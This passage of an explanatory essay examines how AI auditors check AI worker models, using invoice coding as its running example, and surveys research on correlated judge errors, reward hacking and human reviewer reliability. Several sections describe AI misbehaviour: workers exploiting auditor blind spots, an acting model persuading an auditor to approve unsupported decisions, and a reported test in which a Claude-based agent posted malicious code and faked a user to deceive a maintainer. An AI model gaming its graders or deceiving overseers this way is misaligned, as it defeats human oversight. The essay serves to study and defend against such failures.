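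A firm might instead have people check every item on which the panel's judges disagree. On Kohli's main dataset, people would have checked 681 of 1,000 items, and the judges would have agreed on a wrong answer for 29 of the other 319. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the judges' errors may be less correlated on clearer tasks.

Some newer models share fewer errors on a more practical task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and the work of coding agents met specific requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% and 20.6%. This is still more than chance, since independent models with the same error rates would share less than 10% of their combined errors. But it leaves many errors for a second auditor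 to catch, and majority voting improved accuracy, with diminishing returns.

### What makes errors overlap, and what helps

Models can share mistakes because one is built on another. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that reads images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, also had more similar errors. Shared training data is another likely cause, though these comparisons don't isolate it. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

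A model auditing its own work is the clearest case to avoid. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

A model from another company can find additional errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6:

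| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in separate sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |

If the two reviewers in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, the pair would have found about 96 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and Song couldn't verify the records of the Claude reviews against the original output. One Claude run found 56 errors, while another found 29.

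The other companies' models also raised new kinds of false alarm. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the model flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. An auditor with older training data could likewise reject an invoice code for a new kind of software.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much diversity helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. When the more accurate model of a pair accepted a false claim, the other rejected it only about 40% of the time.

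Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate auditor may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family. Reading the verdicts with probes instead of asking the models directly reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because each model's verdicts became more accurate.

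In a learning stack, both auditors would normally train on the same corrections. A firm could give each auditor half, but Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit when they split the probes' training data this way. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and not at all for the other, and shared errors did not fall. With half the data, the better probe in each pair also became slightly less accurate.

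They also developed a way to expose some shared errors without human labels, by asking two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both, they share an error. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims a typical pair both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 2–11% were. An invoice firm could similarly ask its auditors whether a receipt belongs in "Purchases" and, separately, whether it belongs in the director's loan account. But auditors that consistently choose the wrong account would pass this test.

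### Is it easier to judge a critique than an answer?

A second auditor can also judge the first auditor's reasoning instead of checking the work from scratch. A reviewer could then read two auditors' arguments about an invoice, or judge a dispute about those arguments. This would help if each step were easier than the one before.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on exam questions. A critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them and gives a final answer. A second-level critic does the same with two critiques, and a third-level critic with two second-level critiques. The table shows how often the final answers to mathematics questions were right. The questions differ between columns, so only results within the same column can be compared.

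| | People judging people | People judging Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-14B judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 66.3% | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 68.8% | 34.6% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% | 35.2% |
| Third level | 93.8% | 65.6% | 35.9% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level. Part of the gain came from the additional work, because a critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort. The critique of critiques was more accurate by 4 percentage points in mathematics and by 0 to 2.6 points in the other four subjects. Each subject had 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points. The results suggest that judging critiques can be easier than judging answers, but outside mathematics they show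 hardly any advantage over a vote.

People could also improve on an AI that was better at the task than they were. Qwen2.5-72B answered 63.3% of the mathematics questions correctly and people working alone answered 43.8%, but people who judged its answers reached 68.8%. Across two subjects and two models, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons. But adding more levels did not reliably help, as the third level was less accurate than the second in three of four cases.

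AI judging AI gave the weakest results. Critiques at any level rarely improved much on the models' first answers. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model often got wrong, where there was more room for improvement. Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it received was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. The models tested are small and old, and current ones may be much better critics. But a chain of auditors can fail in the same way if each one trusts the reasoning it receives.

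### Showing the auditor more

Some errors can't be detected from the output alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about house extensions, then answered that it could not estimate the cost of adding a second floor from them. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

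They then tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but scored lower without the document than Gemini did with it.

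The auditor may not need the whole document. In another test, the sentences most relevant to each claim made up 11% of the source. A judge that saw only these sentences found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

The wrong information can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. On news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the original article reduced balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%, because the judge started rejecting correct sentences that the human summary didn't mention. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. An invoice auditor should therefore see the bank record for the payment it is checking, but a similar client's correctly coded receipt could mislead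 it.

Missing information matters more when the auditor's criticism leads to automatic repairs. In a test of following instructions on matters such as length and format, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without any criticism, and 88% when the criticism came from a judge that had seen the instructions.

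In the earlier example, 400 wrong codes look right to every auditor. Suppose that seeing which bank card paid makes those errors as easy to spot as the others. One auditor with the card records would then miss 444 wrong codes, the same number as two auditors without the records, and the firm would avoid the second auditor's false alarms. Two auditors with the records would miss about 49.

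## What happens when the worker model is trained to pass the audit?

An auditor that only filters outputs doesn't change how the worker model behaves, so the worker keeps making the errors the auditor misses about as often as before. But the firm can also use the auditor's verdicts to train the worker through reinforcement learning. The worker proposes codes, the auditor scores them, and the worker becomes more likely to propose codes that score well. This is tempting because the auditor's verdicts cost almost nothing, while a human reviewer's cost £1 each.

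Training the worker to pass the audit rewards any answer that passes, including errors the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor always passes "Purchases" for a supermarket receipt but sometimes flags the director's loan account, even when the groceries were private and that is the right code. If the auditor is used only as a filter, it lets through the private groceries that the worker happens to miscode. Training on its verdicts also rewards "Purchases" more reliably than the right code, so the worker may start to miscode receipts that it used to get right.

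A check used as a reward therefore has to meet a stricter standard. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checks for robots, the check's score must not be wrong anywhere a search could reach. Training is such a search, so even rare scoring errors matter.

### Fifty rounds of training for approval

Suppose 95% of the worker's outputs are correct, 4.5% are errors that the auditor always catches, and 0.5% are errors that it always passes. The auditor also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its chance of passing, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

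| Rounds | Correct | Errors the auditor catches | Errors it can't see | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 93.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 0% | 47.1% | 97.4% |

The first round of training cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.6%. After that, the ratio of invisible errors to correct outputs grows by about 5% per round. After 45 rounds, the worker makes more errors than it did before training, and the auditor passes all of them. The pass rate never falls, so a firm that watched only this number would see steady progress. After 50 rounds, 6,400 wrong codes per 100,000 get through, compared with 500 if the firm had used the same auditor only as a filter.

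The growth in this example comes entirely from false alarms. If the auditor passed every correct output, the invisible errors would stay at about 0.5%. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) explains that reweighting alone makes accepted answers more common but doesn't change the mix of right and wrong ones among them. The example also assumes that every correct output has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round. If the auditor always flagged the same 5%, those outputs would disappear in the first round and the growth would stop.

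Real training is more complicated because a model uses the same weights for every input. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems from a faulty checker, which accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same wrong answer, the rate averaged 16% after training, but it varied too much between runs to show a clear increase. With larger training steps, the rate rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

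Training pushes the model towards a kind of wrong answer on every problem where the checker accepts it, and away from it on every problem where the checker rejects it. An invoice auditor that wrongly accepts "Purchases" for one odd supplier may therefore do little harm, while one that accepts it for almost anything from a shop teaches the worker a general habit. In the multiplication test, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The firm should first fix the auditor's failures to catch mistakes that recur across many suppliers and that the worker already tends to make.

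### Over-optimising a learned score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a language model was then trained to get high scores from the smaller models. The scores the gold model gave its answers rose at first and then fell, even as the scores from the smaller models kept rising.

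One of their methods has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model likes best. The gain in gold score then follows the formula

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, α sets the early gain and β sets the damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, and at *d* = 4 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also held for up to 60,000.

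Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage, but the benefit of adding labels grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the safe amount and increases the achievable gain by only about 40%.

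A better grader also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI graders that scored answers against lists of criteria. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel of judges 76–82% of the time. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. The stronger grader agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to the panel's. But when it credited the model with satisfying a criterion for the first time, the panel still disagreed in 15–21% of medical cases and 19–28% of science cases.

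A grader's average accuracy doesn't show how easily a model can exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. As with a teacher's errors, the model can learn only the systematic part of the grader's error, which is the bias. For instance, it can learn to write longer answers if the grader gives them higher scores.

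### Does retraining the auditor help?

In a learning stack, new corrections keep retraining the auditor. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether such retraining prevents over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model against it again. As in the earlier work, a larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of people.

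The gap between the reward model's score and the true score shrank from round to round, because the reward model was now trained on the kinds of answers it had scored too highly. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design tested.

Training the reward model on all past labels worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was also safer, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover. For an invoice firm, this is another reason to keep every correction, and it suggests training each new worker from a clean copy of the original model instead of from last week's worker.

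Retraining can also make a blind spot worse, because a worker that exploits it also shapes the auditor's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which a model produces poor answers that score highly, and retraining on those answers reinforces the reward model's errors. In the paper's small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. An auditor that reads only the text of a receipt has a similar problem with the director's groceries.

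The proposed remedy adjusts the language model's training to account for its effect on the reward model. The practical method compares scores from the reward model's two latest versions. If an answer's score fell after retraining, the older version had probably overrated it, so such answers get less credit. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained the standard way in 55% of the comparisons that had a winner, but nearly half of all comparisons were ties. A method that calculated the correction from the true preferences won 63%, but a firm would have to ask people to get those preferences.

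### Why the auditor's verdicts can't expose its own mistakes

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied whether a training process could stop this kind of exploitation by itself. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check (the verifier) accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by running a program against tests. They call an accepted wrong answer a *hack*. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are hacks.

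Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training maximises *p*, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 80% to 90% while *q* rises from 10% to 25%, the reward goes up but that share falls from 72% to 67.5%.

Moya and colleagues show that *q* depends on two effects. One is "hack bias", which gives hacks more weight in training as they become more common. The other is "leakage", where learning to avoid rejected answers favours hacks even more than correct answers. For example, an invoice worker that learns to avoid unusual accounts may choose the right code more often, but increase its use of "Purchases" even more. Leakage can also work against hacks. In a simple simulation, both reward and correctness improved when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers. When hacks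 started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell throughout.

They then proved that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. Suppose the auditor accepts both "Purchases" and the loan account for a supermarket receipt. Imagine one world in which all such receipts are for the business and another in which all are private. The auditor gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same records. No monitor that sees only these records can tell the two worlds apart. (Deng's proof that old audits guarantee nothing about present fraud works in a similar way.)

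The same argument shows that, without other information, no method can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. Any update that makes "Purchases" less likely would remove errors in the private world, but it would also remove correct codes in the business world. Getting more verdicts from the same auditor or limiting how far training can change the worker doesn't help. Some monitors may still work in practice, because knowledge about the task can rule out some of the possible worlds.

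True labels from audits also rule out worlds. The labels can be used to train the model away from the hacks that people find, but hacks and correct answers depend on the same weights, so this correction can suppress both, as it did at first in a simulation. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. At each moment, any probability that the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct answers.

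The correction also has to be strong enough. If the audits cover all the hacks, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common when

λ‖*P*∇*h*‖² > ∇*h* · *g*.

Here *h* is the probability of a hack, ∇*h* is the change in the model's weights that would increase it fastest, and *g* is the change due to the reward. *P* removes the part of ∇*h* that points along *g*, and λ is the correction's strength, which the developer chooses. The left side is the correction's push against hacks, and the right side is the reward's push towards them. If the reward pushes almost directly towards hacks, *P* removes most of the correction, and λ has to be very large.

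One test of the method used a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when all accepted answers were audited during training, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were.

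This is strong evidence that true labels can reverse the decline, but checking a quarter of the passed invoices would mean 23,000 checks a week. The main experiment didn't test a lower rate, which would make the correction less reliable because each hack that people find would have to represent more unchecked ones. The test was also unusually harsh, because the model's initial training examples contained as many hacks as correct answers. The theory doesn't cover an auditor that raises false alarms or retrains, and the invoice auditor does both.

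### When the worker argues its case

An auditor that reads explanations can also be persuaded by them. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a 2026 experiment with 150 borderline cases in purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of AI models' weaknesses. In each case, one model made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An auditing model gave a first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the deciding model could then respond before the auditor's final verdict.

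In 12% of cases, the auditor was suspicious at first, received no new evidence and still approved the decision, often with caveats. When the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations as evidence, this fell to 4%. The overall rate of false approvals fell from about 11% to about 5%. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, especially those where the acting model could read the auditor's full reasoning and so could address its specific objection.

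When the acting model had no chance to respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. The sample is small, and a true rate of 11% would still give about a 5% chance of seeing none. The experiment's author suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if it receives new evidence or explains why the objection no longer matters, but concedes that a rule this strict could also block legitimate clarifications.

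Nobody had trained the acting model to persuade. If its reward depended on the final verdict, training would reinforce any explanation that won approval, whether or not it contained evidence.

In early proposals for predicting human judgments, the people trying to fool the predictor were spammers. When the prediction is used as the reward, training itself searches for ways to fool it. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is now much more pessimistic about such training than those proposals were. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published by Forbes Australia, reports that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

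Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. It then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

Better grading is still part of Christiano's answer. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, Patel (2026) summarises the view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

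### Checks that the worker can't learn to pass

A firm can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the worker, such as random audits by people or grades from a separate model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family grades the worker's answers every 20 training steps, alongside the judge that provides the reward. If the gap between their scores widens during training, that is a sign of reward hacking, though the stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

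*Rubric Dropout* describes a method that leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the list the model trains against keeps changing. An invoice auditor with ten checks might similarly apply a random seven at each step. This makes it harder for the worker to rely on a quirk of one check, but doesn't help with errors that all ten miss. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary method that repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

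A critic can also help the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics quickly learned to exploit the weaker, fixed judge that graded it. When a second model learned to criticise the answers, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the first model reached a higher peak accuracy. But without limits, the critic may itself learn to fool the judge.

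In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. A computer can work out exactly which facts settled each decision, so the researchers could calculate the true quality of an explanation without relying on anyone's judgment. Before training, the model scored 0.731 out of 1.

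| Check used as the reward | Score according to the check | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Are the cited facts enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Are the cited facts exactly the ones that mattered? | 0.871 | 0.871 |

With the first check, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight facts when three had settled the decision. With the second, it learned almost nothing, because its decisions were already right and nearly every answer got full marks. Only the exact check improved the explanations. Using an AI judge as the reward did no clear harm in this test, so a judgment-based check isn't always worse than a mechanical one.

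Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each check on explanations whose quality they knew. The first check preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, and the second did so about half the time. Together with a short trial run, this test predicted what kind of failure would follow, but not how severe it would be. An invoice firm could test its auditor the same way, on correct and incorrect codes, before using it as a reward.

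All three checks in the table are mechanical, as was the one that looked at only two digits, so a test that requires no judgment can still be inadequate if it covers only part of the task. Software can check exactly whether an invoice's amount matches the bank payment, but a worker model rewarded only for that wouldn't learn which account the expense belongs in.

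## Are human corrections still reliable when errors become rare?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a reviewer misses 20% of wrong codes and changes 2% of right codes to wrong ones. These two rates stay the same, but the share of wrong codes among the invoices the reviewer checks falls from 30% to 1%:

| Per 1,000 invoices checked | 30% wrong | 1% wrong |
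|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes repaired | 240 | 8 |
| Right codes changed to wrong ones | 14 | 20 |
| Share of corrections that are mistaken | about 5% | about 71% |

The reviewer is as careful as before, but there are now many more right codes to get wrong. If *q* is the share of checked codes that are wrong, *a* the reviewer's miss rate and *b* the share of right codes that the reviewer changes, the share of corrections that are mistaken is

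*b*(1 − *q*) / (*b*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *a*)).

The models train on these corrections, so their training data can get worse as the stack gets better. The books can also become less accurate. In the last column, the reviewer fixes 8 wrong codes but makes 20 correct ones wrong. At the reviewer's error rates, checking adds more errors than it fixes once fewer than about 2.4% of the checked codes are wrong.

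A second person can prevent most of this damage by confirming each correction. If a second reviewer with the same error rates judges the 28 corrections independently, they will confirm about 6.4 real repairs and 0.4 mistaken ones, so 6% of the confirmed corrections are mistaken. This takes 28 extra checks per 1,000 invoices. But if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's corrections and accepts half of the mistaken ones, more than half of the confirmed corrections will be mistaken.

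### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested people on simulated baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 added mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.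 Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the later session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separated *sensitivity*, how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people want before reporting one. Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand much more evidence. When targets are rare, people therefore miss them more often and usually raise fewer false alarms. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

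The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Invoice reviewers rarely get such feedback, and without it the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include in it items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who no longer sees gross errors might start to "correct" codes that are merely debatable, such as "Stationery" for a box of printer paper. The evidence is mixed, however, as the effect was weak for skin lesions and absent in tests with blood cells and road hazards.

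The two shifts affect the corrections very differently. The table shows 1,000 invoices with 10 wrong codes, for reviewers whose sensitivity never changes:

| Reviewer | Wrong codes repaired | Right codes spoiled | Mistaken corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criterion as before | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| Demands more evidence (misses 40%) | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Demands less evidence (changes 4% of right codes) | 9 | 40 | 82% |

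A more reluctant reviewer provides cleaner training data but leaves more errors in the books.

Most of this research involves searching images, while an invoice reviewer interprets text. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) provides some evidence about text. Its annotators assigned labels such as "vegetarian" to the writers of more than 10,000 short texts, and the project later re-examined texts where people and a language model disagreed. Among these texts, more than 90% of the annotators' original labels were right for eight of the nine categories, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases where a label applied. The miss rate across all texts was probably lower, since these were the disputed ones. The pattern still suggests that missed labels can be a bigger problem in routine labelling than wrong ones.

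Reviewers' standards can also change as they see more outputs, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift* in 2024. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work out and revise those criteria while grading. A reviewer's first hundred corrections may therefore follow different rules from the next hundred, and an auditor trained on both would learn a mixture of the two.

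### Agreeing with the machine

Reviewers usually see the worker's proposed code and often the auditor's opinion. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that showing annotators a language model's labels can make them less accurate when the model is wrong, because they may adopt its suggestions uncritically.

In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with either its reasoning or just a confidence score did worse than raters who had no AI help. Seeing the verdict alone had no statistically clear effect in these cases, so people seem to follow a machine most readily when its verdict comes with apparent support.

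Checking the answer carefully may not help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

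GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they had also received research tips from GPT-4. They could have done as well by accepting every answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the research made them more confident in its answer, though less so than on the questions it got right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Similarly, a reviewer who looks up a supermarket and learns that it sells coffee and printer paper may feel surer that the director's receipt belongs in "Purchases".

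The participants weren't experts, and the questions were hard for them. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, so the experiment can't show how the participants would have done without them. But the result is a warning for firms that measure a review's quality by the time spent on it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people answered correctly more often when their conversations with the model were shorter. This would fit with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A team can become more accurate this way even if nobody checks the answers that the person can't judge, which most need checking.

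### Losing practice

Reviewers who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that detects growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The centres didn't assign procedures to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or a seasonal effect could also explain the drop.

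A later trial did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
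| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after AI use ended than before it began. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a modest decline, but hardly one as large as that in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths.

Doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies all the time, so neither study tested what happens when people lose most of their practice, as reviewers would under a successful learning stack. Reviewers who check ten invoices a week instead of 8,920 may start to forget the job, like Christiano's overseer who steps in once a century. The firm could have reviewers code some invoices from scratch each week, without seeing the worker's code, to keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy is declining.

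### Does escalation help or hurt?

Escalation makes errors more common among the invoice codes that people review. In the first invoice example, 3,200 of the 8,000 escalated codes (40%) are wrong, compared with 4% of all codes. A reviewer who misses 20% of wrong codes and changes 2% of right ones would make 2,560 real repairs and 96 mistaken ones, so fewer than 4% of these corrections would be mistaken. Seeing errors this often also gives reviewers less reason to stop expecting them.

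This protection depends on the auditor's false-alarm rate. If the worker improves until only 0.1% of its codes are wrong, but the auditor still misses 20% of those and flags 5% of correct codes, reviewers receive 80 wrong codes among 5,075 invoices. About 61% of their corrections are then mistaken. The false-alarm rate has to fall along with the worker's error rate, both to keep the corrections reliable and to shrink the workload.

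Escalated cases are also harder for people to judge, as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. If invoice reviewers miss 30% of the wrong codes among escalated invoices and change 10% of the right ones, about 18% of their corrections are mistaken, which is much worse than 4% but still far better than 71%.

Some kinds of error can also be rare among the escalated invoices, even though errors in general are common there. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who finds wrong vendor codes all day may still miss a receipt for a director's personal groceries if one appears only once a week.

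Reviewers' mistakes cause the biggest problem in the random audits. Of the 920 passed invoices that reviewers check in the first example, 8 have wrong codes. The reviewer who fails to fix 20% of wrong codes and spoils 2% of right ones would fix about 6 of the 8 and spoil about 18 right codes, so about three quarters of the corrections would be mistaken. The firm counts each correction as 100 wrong codes when it estimates its error rate, so it would conclude that about 2,500 wrong codes had passed, instead of 800.

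The firm can fix this estimate with the same formula that corrects for an auditor's mistakes. Reviewers changed 2.68% of the codes they audited, which gives

(2.68% − 2%) / (100% − 20% − 2%) ≈ 0.87%,

the true share of wrong codes among the passed invoices. But the firm has to know its reviewers' error rates, and here a small mistake matters a lot. If it thought that reviewers changed 2.5% of right codes instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to about 0.23%. Having a second person confirm the corrections is safer, and for the random audits it means only about 25 extra checks a week.

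### Planting known errors

Airports use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags. When screeners spot one, they learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss too many have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, though the data on screeners' performance are secret.

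Their own experiments tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one of them, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers added displays that always contained a target, usually the same letter. For the letter that was usually planted, students found 78.9% of the real targets, up from 70.5% without planting. For the letter that was seldom planted, they found 69.9%, up from 66.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, a letter that was never planted became no easier to find. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted letter and didn't make them search the display more thoroughly overall.

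Planting only wrong vendor codes will therefore probably do little to help an invoice firm catch private groceries. The firm can only plant kinds of error that it already knows about.

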